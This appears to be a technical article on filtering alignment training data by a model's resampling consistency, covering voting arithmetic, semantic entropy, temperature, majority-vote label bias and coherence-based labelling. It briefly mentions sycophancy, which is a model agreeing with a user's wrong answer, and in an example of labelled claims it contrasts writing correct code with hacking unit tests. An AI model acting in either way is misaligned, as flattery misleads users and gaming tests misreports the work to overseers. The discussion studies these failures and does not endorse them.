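# Using a model's own resampling consistency to curate alignment training data

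## What is a consistency filter, and how is consistency measured?

A consistency filter is a rule for choosing a language model's training data according to how often the model's own responses agree. A language model generates text by randomly sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Resampling means running the same model on the same prompt several times with random sampling on. The consistency score is the share of outputs that agree, either with each other or with a given target, and the filter keeps, drops or weights each training example by that score. This requires no answer key or human labels, which is most useful for alignment data, the examples meant to teach a model to be honest, helpful and harmless, because nobody can look up the right response to most of those prompts.

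*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tests models for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth. In one of its prompts, the user thinks the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6) and asks whether that is right. Suppose a model answers ten times, and seven responses correct the user while three agree. The correction is the majority answer, and its score is 0.7. A filter that requires at least six matching responses keeps the prompt, and the model is trained on one of the seven corrections. A filter that requires eight discards the prompt. If seven responses had instead agreed with the user, the score would still be 0.7 and the first filter would still keep the prompt, but the model would be trained on a sycophantic response. In both cases the training target is a pseudo-label, which means it came from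 a model and not from a person or a checker.

### The data that a filter sorts

The simplest kind of alignment data is the demonstration, a prompt paired with a response for the model to imitate. Developers train on demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the response more probable given the tokens before it. The response may come from a person, another model, or the model being trained.

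A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The older way to use such pairs is to train a separate reward model that predicts the labels, and then to optimise the language model against it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, a textbook by Lambert (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the loss for one pair as

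$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model (usually a copy from before training), $\Delta(y)$ is the gain in a response's log-probability relative to the reference, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the chosen response gains more probability, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance between fitting the labels and staying close to the reference. Plain DPO treats every label as correct, so wrong labels push the model in the wrong direction, which is the usual reason for filtering pairs.

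A constitutional critique is a model's written assessment of a response against stated principles. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. According to Lambert, the method makes data in two ways. To make demonstrations, the model answers a prompt and then revises its answer several times, each time using a principle from a list. The prompt and the last revision go into the training set. To make preference pairs, a model reads two responses alongside some principles and picks the better one. A critique therefore produces a demonstration or a preference label, but it adds a step of judgement that can change from run to run.

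### Agreement with what?

People use "consistency" for at least three measurements, and these can come apart on the same prompt.

One is agreement among the samples. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines the quantity behind it. Each possible answer has a total probability, which is the sum over every chain of reasoning that ends in that answer, and the model's consistency on the prompt is the largest of these totals. Nobody can add up all the chains of reasoning, so in practice one draws $N$ samples with answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and takes the share of the majority answer:

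$$\hat{s}(x) = \max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

Another measure is how often the samples reproduce a given target answer $a^*$, such as the answer in a demonstration that a person wrote. The formula drops the maximum and becomes $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i = a^*]$. In the divisor example, where seven samples correct the user and three agree, a demonstration that gives the answer 6 scores 0.7, while a faulty demonstration that confirms the user's 8 scores 0.3. Agreement among the samples is 0.7 for both, because it does not depend on the demonstration.

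The remaining measurement is whether the same model reaches the same verdict again when shown the same two responses or the same critique task. Plain resampling is a weak test here. If a judge always picks whichever response comes first, ten repeats with a fixed order give ten identical verdicts and a perfect score. Swapping the order in five of the ten makes each response win five times, so the score drops to 0.5 and reveals the bias. Swapping catches only faults that depend on order, so a judge that always prefers the longer response passes both tests.

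Repeated verdicts from recent models tend to agree. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) had three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash Preview repeat the same scoring task three, five or seven times. Each model's agreement with itself, measured by Fleiss' kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.886 to 0.969. Agreement between single calls and human raters was much lower, between 0.56 and 0.75. The paper describes the models' scoring patterns as stable, "correct or not". A consistency filter would therefore pass nearly every verdict, including most that a human rater would dispute.

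### What to do with the score

A developer can keep the examples with high consistency scores, on the theory that an answer the model keeps giving is more likely to be right. A well-established practice in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) keeps the middle scores instead. In this practice, which Lambert describes as difficulty filtering, the developer samples, say, 16 solutions to each problem, checks them against the known answer, and keeps the problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all attempts earn the same reward and the algorithm cannot distinguish between them. Several reasoning models of 2025 used some form of this filtering.

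The two policies favor different prompts. The divisor prompt, at 0.7, fails an "at least 8 of 10" rule but falls inside a 20–80% band, while a prompt with ten matching answers out of ten passes the rule but falls outside the band. They differ because "keep the high scores" uses the score as evidence about the label, while "keep the middle" uses it as a measure of how much the model still has to learn and relies on an answer key for the labels. Using the middle band on data without an answer key therefore selects the prompts whose pseudo-labels are least certain.

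Another option is to keep every prompt and weight it by its consistency score, so that a prompt with a score of 0.7 might count for 0.7 of a full example in the loss. This avoids a sharp threshold, where a prompt with 7 matches counts for nothing and one with 8 counts in full, but it leaves some doubtful labels in the training set.

### Where the idea comes from

Self-consistency began as a way of answering questions that involved no training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted models to write out their reasoning before a final answer, sampled 40 such solutions per question, and took a majority vote over the final answers, ignoring the reasoning. They hypothesized that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer, while faulty routes are less likely to end in the same place. On GSM8K,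 a set of grade-school word problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B to 74.4%, from 56.5% with greedy decoding, which writes a single solution by taking the most probable token at every step. Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer correlated closely with accuracy, and they suggested using the votes to make better fine-tuning data, which is roughly what a consistency filter does.

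*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of a model's own confidence as a training signal back to work on classifiers, including a 2013 method by Lee that trained on high-confidence pseudo-labels. A classifier labels examples that have no labels, and training then treats its confident guesses as if they were true. The argument for this is that if examples of one class lie close together, the boundary between classes should run through regions with few examples. This argument has no obvious counterpart for long written answers.

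The third precursor is rejection sampling, which involves generating several responses to a prompt, testing them, and fine-tuning only on those that pass. Lambert reports that successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. The test is commonly a reward model's ranking, but in mathematics it can be a comparison with the reference answer.

On paper, then, a consistency filter is rejection sampling with a different test. The difference that matters is what the test depends on. An outside check, such as a reference answer, a proof checker or a human label, does not depend on the opinion of the model in training. It can throw out an answer that the model gives ten times out of ten, and it can keep a correct answer that turned up once. A consistency filter can do neither. (A reward model falls somewhere in between, since its training labels come from elsewhere but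 it remains a learned judge with faults of its own.)

A model can be consistently wrong on many questions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model each question of a multiple-choice general-knowledge test ten times. On 16% to 18% of the questions, depending on the sampling settings, the model gave the same wrong answer at least nine times. A filter that accepts any answer given at least nine times out of ten would keep all of these wrong answers.

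### How to tell whether two outputs agree

Everything so far assumes that a program can tell when answers agree. If the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, the program can extract it from each response and compare the strings. Wang and colleagues, for example, took the first number after the words "The answer is". Exact match ignores the reasoning, so a sound derivation and a nonsensical one count as agreeing if both end in 6. A larger limitation is that most alignment data has no final answer to extract. He and colleagues note that many general tasks lack suitable criteria for a vote.

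For free text, the standard approach is to group responses by meaning. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) use the example of asking a model for the capital of France. Suppose it answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is 0 when one outcome has all the probability. Over the three strings it is 0.94, which overstates the model's doubt, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Merging them gives that answer a probability of 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues call this entropy over meanings semantic entropy.

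1. Sample several responses to the prompt.
2. Take the responses in pairs, attach the question to each, and ask a small language-inference model whether the first implies the second and whether the second implies the first. If both hold, put the two responses in one group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the responses within each group.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, $-\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$.

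The comparison has to include the question, because the word "Paris" alone implies nothing. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand, the two-way test matched their labels 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another.

Semantic entropy and the consistency score are closely related, but they do not rank prompts identically. Ten responses that split 7–3 and ten that split 7–1–1–1 both have a consistency score of 0.7, because the score depends only on the size of the largest group. Their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94. The number of groups is also informative. On TriviaQA, a trivia test, ten samples fell into 1.89 groups on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The number of groups separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as semantic entropy did (0.79 against 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

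The same Oxford research group described a later version in plain terms in OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). This version includes a variant that needs no token probabilities, so it works with models available only through a company's interface. The article recommends about five samples and says the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering once. It also lists grouping errors. The system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which of them a disease inflames, and it separated full dates from bare years, so it reported doubt where there was little. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared two-way implication tests with a human rater's groupings and found agreement of between 0.61 and 0.89 on three measures where 1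 is a perfect match. That is usable, but a filter with a sharp threshold will inherit all of those disagreements.

A general-purpose language model can also judge whether responses match, which OATML describes as the easiest option, though slightly more expensive. The judge can answer broader questions than "do these mean the same?", and for alignment data it usually has to. Suppose eight of ten responses to a dangerous request are refusals, and the refusals give four different reasons. Grouped by what the model does, the responses score 0.8. Grouped by reason, they might score 0.2 or 0.3. The model has no single true consistency score, so someone has to decide which differences matter before counting. Africa and Mani test one such choice. They have the model answer in three formats (plain, with step-by-step reasoning, and as structured data) and keep the example only if the plain answer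 agrees with at least one of the others.

Some outputs cannot be grouped. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) sampled ten long arguments per question on moral dilemmas and matters of public opinion, inferred a ranking of values from each argument, and averaged the rank correlation over all pairs. Consistency was higher on everyday dilemmas than on questions about technology, crime or politics. A graded score like this would probably suit a filter for value-laden demonstrations better than a yes-or-no match, though the paper used it to measure models rather than to select data.

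Then there is the cheap substitute. Instead of sampling at all, one can take an existing response $y$ of $T$ tokens and compute its average log-probability under the model:

$$\frac{\log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{T}$$

The numerator is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, and the calculation takes a single pass through the model. But the score measures how predictable a particular wording is, not how often the model would reach the same conclusion. A 100-token response in which every token has probability 0.9 looks very predictable token by token, yet the model would produce that exact text only about once in 38,000 tries, even though it might give the same advice in other words every time. For this reason, He et al. treat certainty scores computed from token probabilities and agreement across samples as separate families of measures.

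How well the substitution works depends on what is being chosen. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, compared log-probability with correctness across six benchmarks and several families of open models. Across different prompts in one dataset, answers with a higher log-probability were often more likely to be correct. Among different responses to the same prompt, the relationship was weak and could be positive or negative. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar: picking the single sample with the highest log-probability helped much less than a vote over the same samples. So average log-probability may be acceptable for deciding which prompts to keep, at least where the answers resemble benchmark answers, but it seems a poor way to choose the winner of a preference pair. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, base models (those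 without later training as assistants) showed a negative correlation. Their more probable answers were more often wrong, which should worry anyone who works on alignment data.

### How noisy the score is

A score from ten samples is an estimate. If the model's true rate of giving some answer is $p$, and the $N$ samples are independent, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

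For $p = 0.7$ and $N = 10$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.021}$, or about 0.145. With seven matches out of ten, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.4 to 0.9.

What this does to a threshold follows from the binomial distribution. The probability that an example with true rate $p$ gets at least $k$ matches in $N$ samples is

$$\sum_{j=k}^{N}\binom{N}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{N-j}$$

For $p = 0.7$ and a rule of at least 8 out of 10, the three terms are 0.233, 0.121 and 0.028, so the example passes about 38% of the time. Forty samples with the same 80% cutoff halve the standard error and sharpen the rule considerably:

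| True rate | Passes "at least 8 of 10" | Passes "at least 32 of 40" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 17% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 98% |

If a dataset has many examples with true rates around 0.7, a ten-sample filter admits many of them by luck, and their scores will fall when remeasured. Pinhanez and colleagues take nine matches out of ten to indicate an underlying rate of 0.99. That inference is shaky because, although a rate of 0.99 nearly guarantees a pass, a rate of 0.9 also passes about 74% of the time.

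Small samples also tend to overstate a model's agreement with itself, because the majority answer is whichever one came up most often. They don't have this effect on its agreement with a given demonstration, which is fixed in advance. For example, if a model is split evenly between two answers, its true consistency is 0.5, but the majority share in ten samples averages 0.62. One answer or the other reaches at least 8 of 10 about 11% of the time, compared with about 5% for an answer fixed in advance.

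Average accuracy can hide this inconsistency. In tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, a small Llama model's overall accuracy barely changed across ten repetitions of the benchmark (a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points at the highest temperature), yet the model gave the same answer nine or more times on only 11% of the questions. The changes in individual answers cancel out in the average, but they still affect a filter, which acts on individual examples.

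### Temperature

The score also depends on a setting that has nothing to do with what the model knows. Temperature controls how random each draw is: at temperature $\tau$, the sampler raises every next-token probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the answer is a single token, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the first becomes $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or 0.84, and its chance of passing the 8-of-10 rule goes from 38% to 81%. At temperature 0 the sampler should take the most probable token every time, and every example passes. (Longer responses involve many draws, so no such simple formula gives their score, but the direction is generally the same.)

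Pinhanez and colleagues show that temperature can strongly affect what the filter keeps. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model met their nine-of-ten rule on 53% of questions at temperature 0.3, 25% at 0.7 and 11% at 1.0. Of the answers that passed, 81%, 93% and 94% were correct. Raising the temperature made the filter stricter and the kept answers more accurate, but it discarded most of the data. The same change had little effect on the 70-billion-parameter model, whose pass rate fell from 98% to 94% while the accuracy of its passing answers rose from 81% to 83%. A threshold and temperature tuned on one model may therefore select quite different data on another.

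Lowering the temperature to get better consistency scores does not make a model's answers more reliable. *LLM4Trust* (2026), which had models assess trust between parties, found that lower temperatures gave more identical outputs over five runs, with no clear link to accuracy. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* notes that low temperatures also narrow the range of reasoning the model tries, so agreement at a high temperature is more informative. But very high temperatures make the answers worse. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy best distinguished right answers from wrong ones at an intermediate temperature of 0.5, on the older OPT models they tested. Some current models don't allow meaningful temperature adjustment, so the study of automated scoring had to limit its resampling tests to the four models that did.

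## When is a model's agreement with itself evidence that it is right?

A consistency filter relies on the majority answer usually being correct, and the arithmetic of voting shows when that holds. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample independently gives the right one with probability $p$. For an odd number of samples $N$, the majority answer is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{N-j}$$

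If a model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 15 samples is correct about 79% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, that falls to about 21%, and taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely.

| Chance that one sample is right | Majority of 15 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.45 | 35% | 16% |
| 0.55 | 65% | 84% |
| 0.60 | 79% | 98% |
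| 0.70 | 95% | over 99.9% |

A vote amplifies whichever answer the model is already most likely to give. If there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the samples. For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over six wrong ones, the right answer will almost surely win, given enough samples. Mathematics problems often work like this, because faulty solutions tend to end in different numbers. But many judgements about conduct have only two options, such as whether to comply or refuse, prefer response A or B, or correct the user or agree, so all of the model's errors fall on the same wrong answer.

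### The part of the error that more samples remove

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a majority pseudo-label in two. Population-majority bias, $b$, is 1 if the model's most probable answer to the prompt is wrong and 0 if it is right. Finite-rollout variation, $v$, is the chance that a limited number of samples elects some answer other than the most probable one. With two possible answers, the chance that the pseudo-label is wrong is

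$$u = b + (1-2b)\,v, \qquad v \le e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}$$

If the model is more likely to choose the correct label, the error rate of the majority vote is $v$, which shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. The exponential bound on $v$ is loose, since at $p=0.6$ with 15 samples it allows an error rate of 74%, while the true rate is 21%. If the model is more likely to choose the wrong label, the error rate is $1-v$, so the vote is correct only by chance, and this becomes less likely as $N$ grows.

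Suppose every prompt in a dataset has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability 0.7 on 80% of prompts and 0.3 on the other 20%. Majority voting over 15 samples mislabels 23% of the prompts. With 101 samples the figure falls to 20%, and more sampling won't lower it further. Filtering by consistency doesn't help either, because both kinds of prompt produce exactly the same distribution of consistency scores, so any threshold keeps them at the same rate.

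A high consistency score is evidence of correctness only to the extent that confident right answers outnumber confident wrong ones. The Llama tests by Pinhanez and colleagues showed that this ratio varies from model to model, so someone has to measure it with an outside check on at least a sample of the data. Wang, Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that population-majority bias generally cannot be identified, let alone corrected, without external supervision.

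One training method uses the majority share, the fraction of samples that give the most common answer, only to estimate how likely a label is to change on resampling. It makes more cautious updates on prompts where the share is low. On a set of competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way reached 45.8% accuracy, compared with 42.0% when every prompt had the same setting. The method does not correct bias, which can be extreme. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on its own votes on 30 problems from AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, the majority share approached 1 while nearly all the majority answers remained wrong.

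### Why one model's samples share their mistakes

Samples from one model are independent only in the sense that, given the prompt, no draw affects another. They all come from the same distribution, which includes any misconception the model picked up in training. Resampling averages out the accidents of a single draw, such as an arithmetic slip or an unlucky turn in the reasoning, but it doesn't remove the misconception. Similarly, weighing yourself fifty times on a scale that reads two kilos high gives you a precise weight that is still two kilos too high.

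Even models trained separately share many mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of the vote's shortfall would arise even without shared mistakes, because it counts weak models as heavily as strong ones. But if 15 independent voters were each right 80% of the time, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time.

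How much they overlap depends on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families and looked for problems on which all four gave the same wrong answer. It found none among 530 mathematics problems and six among 198 graduate-level science questions. The paper sets two of the six aside and traces the other four to a shared convention or heuristic, such as reporting an enthalpy per mole when the question called for something else. Since four separately built models can agree on a wrong convention, ten samples from one of them surely can too.

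### When wrong labels cancel out

So far the argument has taken prompts one at a time, but training adds up the effects of many prompts, and this makes a large difference. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) try to explain why reinforcement learning on majority answers often recovers most of the gain from training on true ones, even though many of the majority answers are wrong. For their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, only about a third of the majority answers in the first batch of mathematics problems were correct.

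In the algorithm they study, the model writes 16 responses to each prompt. A response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches a target and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm subtracts the prompt's average reward from each. Each prompt contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the model's parameters so that its above-average responses become more probable. The algorithm sums the gradients over the batch and changes the parameters once. This sum is $G_{\text{true}}$ if the targets are reference answers and $G_{\text{vote}}$ if they are majority answers.

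Because all prompts share the same parameters, a prompt's own label has very little influence on how training changes the model's output on that prompt. When the parameters moved slightly along one prompt's gradient, the output on that prompt changed less than twice as much (by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9) as it did when they moved along the gradient of a different prompt. In a batch of 64 or more, each prompt's own gradient therefore accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. The first batch had 76 prompts with a wrong majority answer and at least one correct response. To a first approximation, the vote-based update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the other prompts' gradients outweighed the effect of the wrong label.

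What matters, then, is what the wrong labels add up to. Wilson and colleagues write the vote update as a part along the true update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\gamma)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp, \qquad \cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{true}}) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt{(1-\gamma)^2 + R^2}}, \qquad R = \frac{\lVert E_\perp\rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{true}}\rVert}$$

The number $\gamma$ is the shrinkage. It makes the step shorter, much as a lower learning rate would. The perpendicular part is the misdirection, and it moves the model somewhere that the true labels would not. Its relative size obeys

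$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

where $B$ is the number of prompts in the batch, $\varepsilon$ is the fraction with a wrong majority, $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical lengths of the per-prompt errors and true gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how far each set points in a common direction (0 means no common direction).

If the errors have no common direction, the length of their sum grows with the square root of the number of errors. The true gradients do have a common direction, so in a large batch the length of their sum grows roughly in proportion to $B$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, equal lengths, and $\rho_g = 0.02$ (close to the value the paper measured), $R$ falls from 0.30 at 64 prompts to 0.18 at 256 and 0.10 at 1,024. If the errors do share a direction, $R$ levels off at $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$,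 however large the batch.

Random flips are the simplest case of errors without a common direction. Suppose each reward flips with probability $\varepsilon$. The average reward is then $1-\varepsilon$ for a correct response and $\varepsilon$ for an incorrect one, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to $1-2\varepsilon$. The expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)\,G_{\text{true}}$. With 30% flips, it is 40% as long as $G_{\text{true}}$ but has the same direction.

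To test this, the researchers kept one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and changed only the rewards. In one condition they flipped rewards at random. In another they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, which pushes every prompt towards brevity. They then estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the true one, corrected for the noise that comes from having a limited number of prompts. (The corrected estimate can slightly exceed 1.)

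| Source of the rewards | Share of rewards wrong | Corrected cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Random flips | 30.8% | 1.036 |
| Length rule | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Length rule | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Length rule | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Vote weighted by the model's confidence | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |

At the same error rate of about 20%, random errors left the direction intact, but errors that followed a common rule nearly destroyed it. Majority votes behaved like the random errors. Their corrected cosine was 1 within uncertainty on all five models tested, which came from two families and had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The errors in the majority votes were hardly more aligned across prompts than those of a random reward.

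When errors share a direction, the harm also depends on how large the shared part is. An off-the-shelf reward model had errors at least as aligned as the length rule's, but its cosine was still 0.982.

### How far the cancellation goes

Matching the true update at each step did not produce the same result. After 20 steps, Wilson and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, with 64 samples per problem. The accuracy of the majority answer had risen from 0.747 to 0.772 with votes as the reward, and to 0.845 with true labels. Single-sample accuracy had risen by 0.237 with votes and 0.262 with true labels. Votes therefore gave about 90% of the improvement that true labels gave in single answers, but about a quarter of the improvement in majority answers. With votes, the model mostly learned to give its existing majority answer more reliably, an effect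 called sharpening.

Training the model on its own majority votes sharpened its existing preferences and also corrected some of its errors. Of 66 hard test problems where the majority answer was wrong before training, 13 had a correct majority afterward, roughly three times the rate that resampling alone would produce. The model never trained on those problems, so the correction must have come from training on other problems.

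The paper acknowledges that its training runs were short and used only one model, from a family that improves even on rewards unrelated to correctness. Errors from successive steps also shared a slight common direction and accumulated a little faster than in a random walk. The cosines in the table exclude prompts on which all 16 responses earned the same true reward. When those prompts were included for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine stayed at 0.985, but the misdirection in an actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75.

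The theory also predicts failure when a model revisits the same prompts until its errors on them build up. That fits the collapse on AIME 2025, where Wang, Wang and colleagues went through the same 30 problems 240 times.

A consistency filter usually scores a dataset once, before training starts, whereas the votes in these experiments came from the current model at every step. When Wilson and colleagues relabelled a later batch with majority answers from the original model, the labels were almost as accurate (33% of majorities were correct, against 35%), but the update delivered only 63% of the true component instead of 98%. The wrong answers that survive filtering are also the ones the model gives repeatedly, and those seem more likely to be misconceptions than slips. If so, the errors left in filtered data would share a direction more often than the errors in unfiltered votes, though the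 experiments did not test this.

### Agreement across examples

Resampling asks whether a model repeats itself on one prompt. One can also ask whether its labels on different prompts fit together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built a labelling method on this idea, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For a labelled dataset $D$ of inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the score is

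$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A labelling contains a contradiction if it marks two different answers to the same problem as correct, or if it ranks A above B and also B above A. Trying every possible labelling would take far too long, so the algorithm searches step by step.

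1. Give random labels to a few examples (usually eight) and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example. Show the model the other labelled examples in its prompt, and take the label that it finds most probable.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, compare the consistent options for the pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $d$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the temperature $T$ declines during the search. Accepting some bad moves early helps the search escape a poor starting point.
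5. Repeat, revisiting old labels as well as adding new ones, and then fine-tune the model on the result.

The paper illustrates the score with claims such as "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests". Marking both as true makes each label easy to predict from the other. Marking both as false is equally consistent, and scores lower only because the pretrained model assigns it a lower probability. The model's prior knowledge therefore determines which consistent labelling scores highest.

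Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on ICM labels for four tasks: checking mathematical solutions (GSM8K), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses (Alpaca), and guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. They compared these models with models trained on true labels or, for Alpaca, on one annotator's label per example. They also trained models on the majority vote of ten GPT-4o labels per example.

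| Task | ICM labels | True or human labels | GPT-4o majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The method in the last column is the closest here to a filter based on resampling, and ICM beat it on every task. The comparison is not a controlled one, though, because the two sets of labels came from different models. The researchers also trained a reward model on ICM labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, a production reward model scored this assistant equal to one trained with human labels. It scored better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The first version of the paper, from Anthropic, used Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its unsupervised assistant won 60% of head-to-head comparisons.

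One ablation seems to conflict with the idea that random errors are harmless. When Wen and colleagues corrupted true labels at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's, the random errors did more damage than ICM's own. But this test put the labels in a prompt, with at most a few hundred examples, where noise has less chance to average out than in a long training run. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels work better because they match the model's own understanding of the task. That is an advantage if the understanding is sound, but the method will also reproduce any flaws in it.

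ICM fails when the model has no strong concept to find. The researchers made a dataset in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. Anthropic also lists long inputs as a limitation, because the method needs many examples in one prompt. Without the contradiction check, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label, which is perfectly predictable but useless.

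Later work suggests that coherence explains only part of ICM's performance. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that showing models a few examples with random labels was enough to recover 53–93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones. Much of the benefit therefore came from showing the model what the task looked like. They also warn that some of ICM's performance on TruthfulQA may come from leakage, and that such techniques may fail where people hold a consistent and salient belief that is wrong.

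### What the coherence theory assumes

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why any of this works. They define the coherence of a full set of answers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ to $n$ prompts as its joint log-probability under the model, with each answer conditioned on the earlier ones:

$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1,\dots,a_{i-1})$$

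ICM is a closely related method that conditions each answer on all the others instead. In information theory, an outcome with probability $P$ takes about $-\log_2 P$ bits to encode, so the most coherent set of answers has the shortest description, given what the model already expects.

In their example, a model puts probability 0.3 on mayonnaise for both burgers and fries. It splits the other 0.7 equally among four combinations, which pair mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries. Asked only about burgers, the model says mustard 35% of the time and mayonnaise 30%, so mayonnaise loses a vote. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, at 0.3 against 0.175 for each of the others. Choosing answers for coherence across prompts can therefore give a different result from choosing the most consistent answer to each prompt.

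A penalty on long descriptions is a form of regularisation because it stops a model from fitting its labelled examples with an arbitrary set of rules. Qiu and colleagues prove that, among such penalties, the one with the best guarantee measures description length with the distribution closest to the one that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest distribution available. The guarantee is a lower bound on accuracy in very unlucky cases. They say that this does not make coherence the best regulariser in practice, and that they ran no head-to-head comparison. It is a conjecture that optimising coherence alone, with no labels, gives the same result as the regularised objective.

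Whether a model's agreement with itself is evidence that it is right depends on the pretrained model being close to the source of correct answers. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic, but a model trained on human writing also learns popular errors, which take few bits to describe. Qiu and colleagues address the objection that their method might settle on a coherent but false belief system. They answer that most such systems contradict the training data and so score poorly, but leave open whether this is enough to single out the right one.

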